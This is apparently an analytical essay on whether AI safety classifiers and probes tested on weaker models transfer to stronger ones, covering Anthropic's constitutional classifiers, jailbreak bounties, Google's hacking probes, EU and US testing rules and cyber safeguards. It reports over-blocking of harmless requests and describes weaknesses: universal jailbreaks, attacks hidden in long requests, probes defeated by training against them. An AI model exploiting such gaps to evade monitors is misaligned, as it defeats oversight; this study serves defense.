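Anthropic also concentrated on the most capable model in each group: Opus 4.6 among those with ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 among those with only ASL-2. This is sensible for misuse, because safeguards that are good enough for the most capable model should also be good enough for weaker models that have them. For sabotage by the model itself, though, Anthropic also reasoned from weaker models to stronger ones, counting its experience with earlier models, and Opus 4.6's continuity with them, as evidence about Opus 4.6. That reasoning is harder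 to apply to Mythos Preview, because the jump from Opus 4.6 was larger, which thezvi describes as "several release cycles big".

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. For each danger, the report again described what Anthropic's models could do, which protections they had and how much risk remained. It also corrected the record on Anthropic's biology classifiers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers were launched in May 2025 but did not run on contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026. According to a news report carried by Webull, a share-trading platform, Anthropic said that it had fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse, but that the incident raised concerns about similar gaps elsewhere. Anthropic now rated the risk from known weapons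 as low, up from "very low but not negligible" in February. It still rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

The February argument had therefore relied on a false premise, that the classifiers were running wherever they should have been. Red-teaming was unlikely to reveal this, because testers attack a classifier that is switched on. A public trial on a weaker model would probably have missed it too, since the fault affected contractors and not the public. The fault also lasted through several releases, so it affected increasingly capable models. A simple check would have been more useful than either of these tests, such as regularly sending a known harmful request through every route to the model and confirming that the classifier blocks it.

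The August report also doesn't help much in judging the safeguards that Anthropic had tested on Opus 4.7, because those mainly targeted hacking, while the company treated biological and chemical weapons, AI autonomy and automated AI research as its core threats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but did not. thezvi thinks the Trust should request one next time, although he was pleasantly surprised by how much Anthropic disclosed.

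### The European rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Commission's 2025 Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models and, unlike Anthropic's policy, makes cyberattacks one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Developers choose their own risk tiers, but these must be measurable. They must also test their safeguards under attack, and the testing must be more thorough the more their decision to release depends on those safeguards.

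The Code reduces this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have been through a full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer also has to know it well, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models. To benefit from the comparison for a particular risk, the new model has to meet three conditions:

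- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities. The developer may ignore negligible errors, and small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

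If the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't need an independent outside evaluation of that risk before release, or to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the two smaller models, it has very little left to do for them.

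The exemption thus covers only models whose risk is equal to or lower than that of the reference model. Mythos Preview could not have used Opus 4.6 as its reference for cyber risk, because Mythos Preview scored much higher on CyberGym. Its ability to produce reliable exploits would arguably also have failed the condition about new ways to cause harm. A less capable model doesn't always qualify either. If a developer removes a classifier from it, the safeguards have changed, and the model may now be riskier than the stronger one.

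The European Commission lets signatories use information about similar models when they identify risks, and they need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. They may also count staged access as a safeguard, for example by admitting more users as monitoring results come in. Under these rules, Anthropic could use false positives and attack patterns from the weaker Opus 4.7 to improve the safeguards on Fable 5 and explain why it chose them, but it would still have to test Fable 5. The Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days to do this for most risks.

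Under the Code, a model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as a reference without a full assessment. This apparent loophole matters less each year, because a new model can't be materially more capable than its reference, and few leading models of late 2026 would be as weak as one from mid-2025.

### Testing by the US government

On 2 June 2026, a week before the release of Fable 5, the US government issued an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Among other things, it established a clearinghouse for government agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it had worked closely with the government on the approach behind the order and promises to take part in the clearinghouse.

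On 30 June, Anthropic also committed to giving designated government testers early access to a model and its safeguards when the model materially advances what AI can do in areas relevant to national security. The testers can measure the model's abilities and try to break the safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. It had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, but now promised more access, staff and computing power.

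Government testing before release, like private red-teaming, tests the safeguards on the stronger model itself but can't reproduce the range of requests the public makes. Government testers may have classified knowledge of real attackers that a company's own red team lacks.

The commitments also leave out the most important terms. Anthropic did not say how long the testers would have, what result would count as a pass, or whether it would delay a release if they objected. It reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is encouraging, but it is the developer's summary of the testers' opinion, and it omits which attacks they tried and how much effort those attacks took.

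The government had no settled standard either. It imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after release, once it learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed way to decide when a jailbreak justifies action, and began drafting a severity scale with other companies. It also called for strong regulation that applied equally to all leading developers.

### Have the thresholds been loosened?

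Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Since version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic has committed to delay only in certain situations involving models that could automate AI research. For example, it will wait for a strong safety argument if it has a significant lead, or catch up on safety if all its competitors have strong protections. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

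Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. It also found that fixed lists of protections for future models were too rigid. OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025. Its framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI promises to say so publicly and to remain more protective than the competitor.

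These replies are reasonable, but they give up much of what made the policies useful. Someone who worked on the original idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes one aim in an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policies were meant to force companies to work urgently on protections, because a company that had declared a certain capability unsafe without them would have to build them before it could proceed. Anthropic's explanation of its rewritten policy, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says this worked for the ASL-3 standard, which led the company to develop better classifiers. That success supports firm requirements, since the standard was binding at the time. Anthropic now hopes to get a similar effect by setting public goals and grading its own progress towards them.

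*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's new Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. It raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, it favours honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep.

The wording of individual thresholds has changed too. On 26 May 2026, two weeks before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold now depends on whether a model can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. thezvi considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to such a weapon. The new wording is stricter in one respect, because it includes weapons with consequences comparable to those of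 COVID-19, while the February Risk Report described weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic says it revised the threshold to track the threat better, and the timing alone does not prove that it had another purpose.

The threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to pin down. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July, when it decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but the overall pace of progress stayed constant because other sources of progress slowed. It said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

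thezvi expects developers to reword a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous but technically stays below it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good decisions so far about what to release. His objection is that a commitment is most useful when a company is in a hurry and has every reason to persuade itself that the rule shouldn't apply. He would allow rules to become more lenient on good evidence, but would set a much higher bar for changing them just before a release. A developer that tests safeguards on a weaker model could meet part of this objection by announcing, before the trial begins, which results would make it postpone the stronger one.

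## Laboratory and red-team tests of classifiers

A developer that wants to show its safeguards are good enough has to let people attack them. Most published results of such attacks on classifiers come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the company's first generation of classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues described the second a year later. Both papers deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they are only indirect evidence about the hacking safeguards Anthropic tried out on Opus 4.7. They do help with the question of transfer between models, because Anthropic changed the guarded model several times.

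### From written rules to a working block

Anthropic starts with written rules, which it calls a constitution. They describe what to block, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals, and what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry. Without the rules about what to allow, the classifier blocks far too many harmless requests.

A language model with no refusal training then writes many example requests that fall under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some of them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier doesn't learn only one way of phrasing a request. Anthropic adds harmless requests written by contractors and trains a language model on the whole collection.

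A classifier that reads requests gives one verdict before the guarded model starts to answer. Checking answers is harder, because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. The answer classifier therefore produces a new score after every token (a word or part of a word), which estimates the chance that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. The system stops the answer at the first token t for which

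s_t > τ,

where s_t is the score and τ is the threshold. It can't take back the words the user has already seen, so the classifier has to react early.

Lowering the threshold τ catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping extra refusals below fixed limits on samples of ordinary conversation. Those limits have to be very low because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 10 requests in a million are dangerous and the classifier blocks 500. Even if it catches all 10, 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

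A developer can make almost any classifier look robust by setting the threshold low enough, so a blocking rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. Both rates can also change when the developer changes which requests are allowed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives from its newest cyber safeguards, but part of the drop comes from the company now letting users look for software vulnerabilities, rather than from the classifier getting better at recognising attacks.

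### The first generation, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype that used classifiers made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to protect that same model, so the classifiers and the model they protected were equally capable. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne to attack the prototype, and an estimated 183 actively took part. Participants had two months to get answers to ten questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten.

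The participants sent in 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but nine met that standard on more than six questions. No report had answers as detailed as an unguarded model's for more than five questions. Sharma and colleagues think even these numbers overstate the attackers' success, because the most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading.

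However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a commercial product. A filter can stop attacks much more easily if it refuses nearly half of all traffic, so the test provides little evidence of how well a commercial safeguard would work on any model, weaker or stronger.

One reported attack looked like a complete success until Anthropic traced it to a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Cunningham and colleagues later found similar bugs and now treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement. Testing safeguards on a weaker model can reveal such bugs before a stronger one is released, if both run on the same infrastructure.

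To build a practical version, Sharma and colleagues trained new classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, using new rules that covered only chemical weapons. This time the classifiers guarded the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They cut the success rate of a large set of synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. They also increased the compute required by 23.7%.

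From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic then let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. According to Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

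In some ways the demonstration was a harder test of the classifiers than real use would be. Participants could have their answers graded automatically, while a criminal would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate repeat offenders and fix the weaknesses they found.

### Do partial jailbreaks matter?

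Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked its testers to find a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs correct help with nearly all of them. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each answer and needs ten of them, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. In their own calculation, the researchers also give credit for partial information, and they still conclude that the classifiers could cut uplift by several orders of magnitude for long projects.

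This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other source of help. In practice, someone could look up a blocked step elsewhere or find a way around it. The argument is also much weaker for hacking, where the attacker may want only one working exploit. Willison's objection is therefore stronger against the cyber safeguards of 2026 than against the weapons classifiers he was writing about.

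Anthropic has since adopted a finer scale. In its June 2026 post on Fable 5, it calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets into the safety margin, and narrow but harmful if it unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Its draft severity framework would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
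- how easily other people can get hold of it

A jailbreak's score for going beyond existing tools depends on the model being guarded, so the same jailbreak could rate as mild on Opus 4.7 and severe on a Mythos-class model.

### The two-stage design

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with an *exchange classifier*, which judges each part of the answer in the context of the request. This made the system harder to bypass, but the classifiers needed 50% more compute.

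To reduce computation, the researchers split the work into two stages. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. Because the small classifier doesn't refuse requests, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In the first version of this design, it passed on about 10% of traffic. It accounted for 77% of the computation because it had to process all traffic.

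Replacing it with a probe removed most of that computation, because the guarded model already produces the activations that a probe reads. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate language model would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines their scores:

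z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. In a month of shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that running the system on Claude Opus 4 traffic would add about 1% to the computation required.

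The design has a weakness that matters for transfer. If the probe misses an exchange, the larger classifier never sees it. The chance of catching an attack is therefore

P(probe passes it on) × P(system then blocks it).

In a hypothetical system where the probe passes on 98% of attacks and the Haiku classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches 93% of attacks overall. If the developer moves to a stronger model and keeps the same classifier, but the new probe passes on only 80% of attacks, the overall catch rate drops to 76%. Even a perfect classifier could not raise it above 80%, because the classifier only receives what the probe passes on.

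### Which model each test guarded

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems under attack, including their own implementation of the first-generation design. The table also includes the prototype and the public demonstration.

| Test | Classifiers | Guarded model | Attackers' effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype bounty | Built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 4,700 hours | None |
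| Public demonstration | Chemical weapons only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 3,700 hours | 1, and 1 borderline |
| First-generation design, later version | Haiku 3.5 for requests, a smaller model for answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 queries | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 queries | 1 |
| Two text classifiers in stages | Haiku 4.5 behind a smaller model | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty |
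| Probe and text classifier | Probe on Sonnet 4.5, then Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 queries, about 1,700 hours | None |

Nobody broke the prototype completely, but testers found four universal jailbreaks in the later version of the same basic design, after an average of 27 hours' work each. This is most likely because the later version refused fewer than one in a thousand production requests, while the prototype had refused nearly half.

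Cunningham and colleagues compare the systems mainly by their "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning jailbreaks that got reasonably detailed answers to at least six of the eight questions. Testers found 13 of these in the first-generation design and one in the newest, or 0.019 and 0.005 per thousand queries. These counts are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. If the two systems had been equally easy to break and testers had found the same 14 vulnerabilities in total, there would be about a 15% chance that one or none came from the newest system. The comparison between the first-generation design and the exchange classifier, which had two vulnerabilities, is even less certain, because the corresponding chance is about 25%.

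For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the marking schemes. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the newer systems may be better than their results suggest. But the guarded model also changed, and comparing the rows does not show how that affected the results.

### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

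Suppose that testers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in n hours is e^(−λn). The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none is the solution of

e^(−λn) = 0.05,

which gives λ = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out anything below the bound.

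After 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, the upper bound on the rate of finding one is one per 1,000 hours. That is not very reassuring for a model with millions of users. One person working full time would take about six months to put in 1,000 hours, but 100 people could do it in ten hours each.

People attacked the newest system for about 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound of one per 580 hours. This bound is weaker than the old prototype's because people attacked the new system for less time. Anthropic also reported on 30 June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but its post doesn't give the hours of testing, so readers can't calculate a bound.

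The formula assumes a constant rate, but the rate changes because attackers learn as they go. In the public demonstration, all four people who passed every question did so in the last two of seven days. If success had been equally likely each day, the chance of this would have been (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. Effort may have varied from day to day, particularly since Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, but people had also had time to learn what the classifiers blocked. A thousand people who each try for three hours are therefore a weaker test than thirty people who each try for 100, although both groups spend 3,000 hours. The one universal jailbreak found in the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find.

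Bounty results also depend on the participants' skill. In the bounty for the system with two text classifiers, nobody found a jailbreak that made the system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert testers outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The bound from a bounty therefore applies to people like its participants, not to specialists or well-funded groups. Better AI tools could also let an ordinary attacker get more done in an hour.

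The rate can also rise when the guarded model gets stronger, because attackers have more reason to try and because jailbreaks may impair a stronger model less. Many jailbreaks make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Opus 4, its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. They measured this on only one model. If a stronger model loses less of its ability under the same jailbreak, a jailbreak that was nearly useless on the weaker model could become useful on the stronger one, even if the classifier stayed the same.

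### Probes against hacking

Google DeepMind has published a test closer to the danger at issue in 2026. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect hacking requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. They compared probes with a text classifier, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to judge each request. Neither method used the model's answers to the requests.

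| Result | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten by an AI model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with the text classifier, which then had to read less than 10% of requests. The combination had a lower error rate than the text classifier alone, although the margins of error overlapped. Google has since deployed probes of this kind. But Kramár and colleagues say they are "a long way from adversarial robustness" in hacking, and attacks on the scale of those in the last row of the table support that.

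These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the attacks were different and Anthropic also checked answers. They show how hard it is to separate attackers from defenders when both ask about the same vulnerabilities. A good result on weapons questions should not make a developer confident about its cyber classifiers. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) also reports uneven results for Llama Guard 3 8B, a public safety classifier from Meta, which caught 85% of the violations in one collection but only 54% of attempts to hijack AI agents, with about the same share of false positives.

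Kramár and colleagues also found that probes can fail when requests get longer, even if the guarded model stays the same. A simple linear probe trained on short requests missed 99% of the attacks placed inside very long ones. The probe they selected, also trained on short requests but combining the scores of individual tokens differently, missed 3%. People give stronger models longer jobs, so a probe could work well throughout a trial that consisted mostly of short requests to a weaker model, then fail on the longer requests that the stronger model receives.

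### Does a classifier transfer to a stronger model?

A clean test would use the same classifier and threshold on two models of different ability and have equally skilled people attack both. No developer has published such a test of the classifiers it uses for its releases. Anthropic moved its bug bounty from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 in 2025, but in the published comparison of those models, the classifier also differs.

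Cunningham and colleagues relied on the work of Sharma and colleagues when they assumed that the change of model mattered little. The earlier paper's closest test of this assumption used a sample of prompts from the bug bounty. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a version of Claude without refusal training and 14% of the time on the normal version. Adding a classifier for requests reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding one for answers as well reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore did more than the guarded model's own refusals. But the comparison changed the model's willingness to help and not its ability, so it doesn't show what happens when the guarded model becomes much more capable.

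Small Haiku classifiers can guard larger models, but larger classifiers still help. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes and found that the larger ones caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate. The pattern was less regular in tests by Kramár and colleagues, where Gemini 2.5 Flash judged hacking requests better than the smaller Flash Lite, but the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse than Flash. Neither group tested classifiers on work too advanced for the classifiers to follow.

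The most direct public test of transfer comes from outside the large laboratories. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents that carry out tasks using add-on skills. Its developers tuned the guard while it protected one model, GLM-5, and then used it unchanged on others. It still prevented many attacks, but the number that got through varied by model, and so did the agents' ability to do their normal work. This suggests that a guard can be useful on a new model without retraining, but that its developer has to measure its performance again. The models were not a series from weaker to stronger, so the test doesn't show whether the guard gets steadily worse as models become more capable.

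Repairs to individual weaknesses may transfer less well. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that attacks developed against one generation of Google's Gemma models seldom produced harmful answers from another. Attackers therefore can't simply reuse everything they learn on the weaker model, but a developer who blocks every known attack on that model may have blocked few of those that would work on the stronger one. The study tested the models' own safety training, though, not a separate classifier that might stay in place from one generation to the next.

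### Does a probe transfer?

Some new models can use a probe trained on an earlier model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four open base models, the raw models from which developers make finished products. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's own chat model made from the same base and to a reasoning model made by training that base on a stronger model's written reasoning.

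Tsatsos measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. On the main set of test requests, changing the model changed the AUC by −0.011 to +0.027, so the old probes worked about as well as before. On a separate set of requests, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

The probes kept working even though further training had changed the models' activations. The direction from the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, while the old probe still measured the old direction. If rotation were the only change, the probe would keep a share of the separation between the two groups equal to the cosine of the angle, or 87% at 30 degrees.

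These results apply to models that share a base and have the same number of activations. They don't cover a move to a larger model, and nobody was trying to fool the probes. The AUC also does not depend on the threshold. If every score rises by the same amount on the new model, the AUC stays the same but the system blocks more people, so the developer would have to check the threshold even where the probe transfers perfectly. The probes already flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests in a set chosen to sound alarming.

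Other work finds less transfer. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that probes trained on finished Mistral and Llama models scored only 0.72 and 0.70 on the base models those models were built from. Tsatsos studied the reverse change with a different kind of probe, so both results can be right. The cosine between the weights of probes from unrelated model families was below 0.02, about what two random directions would give in a space of 4,000 dimensions.

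A probe can also stop working when a developer trains the model to avoid triggering it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a frozen probe stopped detecting harmful text in a small Llama model within the first few steps of such training, because the model's activations for that text moved across the probe's fixed boundary. A new probe trained on the changed model could still detect the text. For a developer moving from a weaker model to a stronger one, retraining the probe is safer than reusing the old one and takes little compute.

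Part of the missing test of text classifiers would also take little work, because Anthropic already has about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming on weapons questions. It could give the same prompts to a weaker and a stronger model behind one fixed classifier, then publish how many harmful answers get through with each. That would isolate the effect of changing the model, at least for old attacks. Anthropic would still have to let people attack the stronger model to find out what new attacks it makes possible.

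## What real use showed: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Opus 4.7, the first public model with its new cyber safeguards, 54 days before Fable 5. The company has published little about what it learned from people using the model in that time, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's tests with the safeguards on and off, complaints from users, and later changes to the rules.

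### What the safeguards blocked

Anthropic monitored three categories of use on Mythos Preview without blocking them. On Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, it blocked two of them by default, prohibited uses and high-risk dual uses. It left the third, ordinary dual uses such as looking for flaws, open to everyone. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi calls the classifiers "a dry run for Mythos". He notes that Anthropic doesn't explain what it does with the probe for ordinary dual uses, and presumes that Anthropic tracks the results somehow.

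For its Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic ran four hacking tests, with and without the safeguards. Two were CyberGym and the Firefox exploit test, which it had also run on Mythos Preview. ExploitBench gives a model flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and counts how many of 16 abilities needed for an exploit it achieves. In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find and exploit a flaw in open-source software without any hints.

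| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 with safeguards | Opus 4.8 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| ExploitBench: average score out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked |
| Firefox: attempts that produced a full exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% | 0 | 0 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a path to a full exploit | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

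With the safeguards on, Opus 4.7 solved about 107 of the 1,507 CyberGym tasks, and Opus 4.8 solved about 15. So Opus 4.8, the more capable model, was less useful to an attacker when safeguarded. This is an encouraging sign that safeguards tested on a weaker model also work on a stronger one, at least when the difference in ability is small.

It is hard to tell why the safeguards worked better on Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes that model's cyber safeguards as improved, but they may just have been stricter, and the card gives no false positive rate to distinguish the two. The tests also don't include anyone rewording a request after a block, so they measure how well the safeguards recognise undisguised hacking.

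The CyberGym results suggest that the safeguards blocked more than Anthropic's categories imply. Looking for flaws was supposed to be allowed, yet they stopped nearly all of this work. This may be because reproducing a flaw means writing an input that triggers it, which looks like the first step of an exploit. Programmers also write such inputs to confirm bug reports.

The safeguards let more through on OSS-Fuzz. With them in place, Opus 4.8 wrote outside a program's permitted memory on 4.9% of targets, compared with 18.1% without them. This is well short of a working exploit, but the result suggests that open-ended searching for flaws is harder to recognise as risky than a request to reproduce a particular flaw.

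### A deliberately weakened test model

The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview depends heavily on the test. It was ten percentage points on CyberGym, but Mythos Preview produced full Firefox exploits 59 times as often. Opus 4.8, the second trial model, closed 57% of the gap on CyberGym, 29% on ExploitBench and 11% on full Firefox exploits. It was therefore much closer to Mythos Preview than Opus 4.7 had been at reproducing flaws, but only slightly closer at writing the exploits that safeguards most need to stop.

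Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training, but it is unclear how well this worked. According to thezvi, the Opus 4.7 system card lists scores on CyberGym of 73% for that model and 74% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was clearly better at software engineering in general, so you would expect a flat hacking score if the reduction had worked. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, published nine days earlier, gave Opus 4.6 only 67%. By that figure, Opus 4.7's hacking skills improved despite the attempt to reduce them.

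The Firefox test also suggests that capability grew. Opus 4.7 got partial control of the program in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for Opus 4.6, although Anthropic's later card reports 35.2% for Opus 4.7 for partial control or better. Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the reduction to settle the question.

The reduction probably made the trial only slightly less representative. It should hardly affect false positives, which depend mostly on what ordinary people ask. It could have made finished exploits rarer in the trial, but they would have been rare anyway, since Opus 4.6 had produced a finished exploit in only 0.8% of its Firefox attempts.

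The training that weakened Opus 4.7 may also have changed how the model represents hacking internally. If so, probes would read different signals in Opus 4.7 than in a normally trained model, and a probe could work well on one and badly on the other. This is speculative, but Anthropic could check it by comparing probes on the weakened and normal versions.

### Exemptions for security professionals

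Anthropic opened the Cyber Verification Program with Opus 4.7 because the model's safeguards were bound to block some legitimate security work. The early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose contracts prevented Anthropic from keeping their data. Anthropic later let them join through a separate workspace with data retention switched on. With that data, Anthropic could review what an exempted user had done, so it could replace a block with monitoring.

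By July, the programme had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explains that approval lifted the blocks on high-risk dual uses, while prohibited uses such as writing ransomware stayed blocked. Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. It expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved users. Customers who used Claude through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex could not join.

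In October, Anthropic replaced the single level with three, as described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
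| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on power grids or systems that link banks | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 |

The new tiers suggest that one exemption for everyone was too crude. Someone who analyses malware doesn't need permission to attack a power grid. With a single level, Anthropic had to give that person the same freedom as someone who does need it, or refuse one of them. Demand for exemptions also seems high. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks but warns that it currently needs longer because so many people are applying.

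In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the programme to the identity checks that banks must make before they open an account. This part of the trial transfers easily to a stronger model partly because a passport check works the same way whichever model the applicant wants to use. Mistakes become more serious, though, because a stolen account with an exemption is more useful to an attacker when it gives access to a stronger model. Anthropic now requires stronger logins, and in December it will stop Defense Access customers from using long-lived digital keys.

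### How many harmless requests did the safeguards block?

Users complained about the new safeguards within weeks. According to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which relays an article from The Register, people filed more than 30 reports in April on the GitHub page for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The reports were about blocks on apparently harmless content, including prompts in Russian, exercises from a cybersecurity course and work in structural biology. Another complaint was that the system ignored an approved exemption when a customer connected to the model through its own software.

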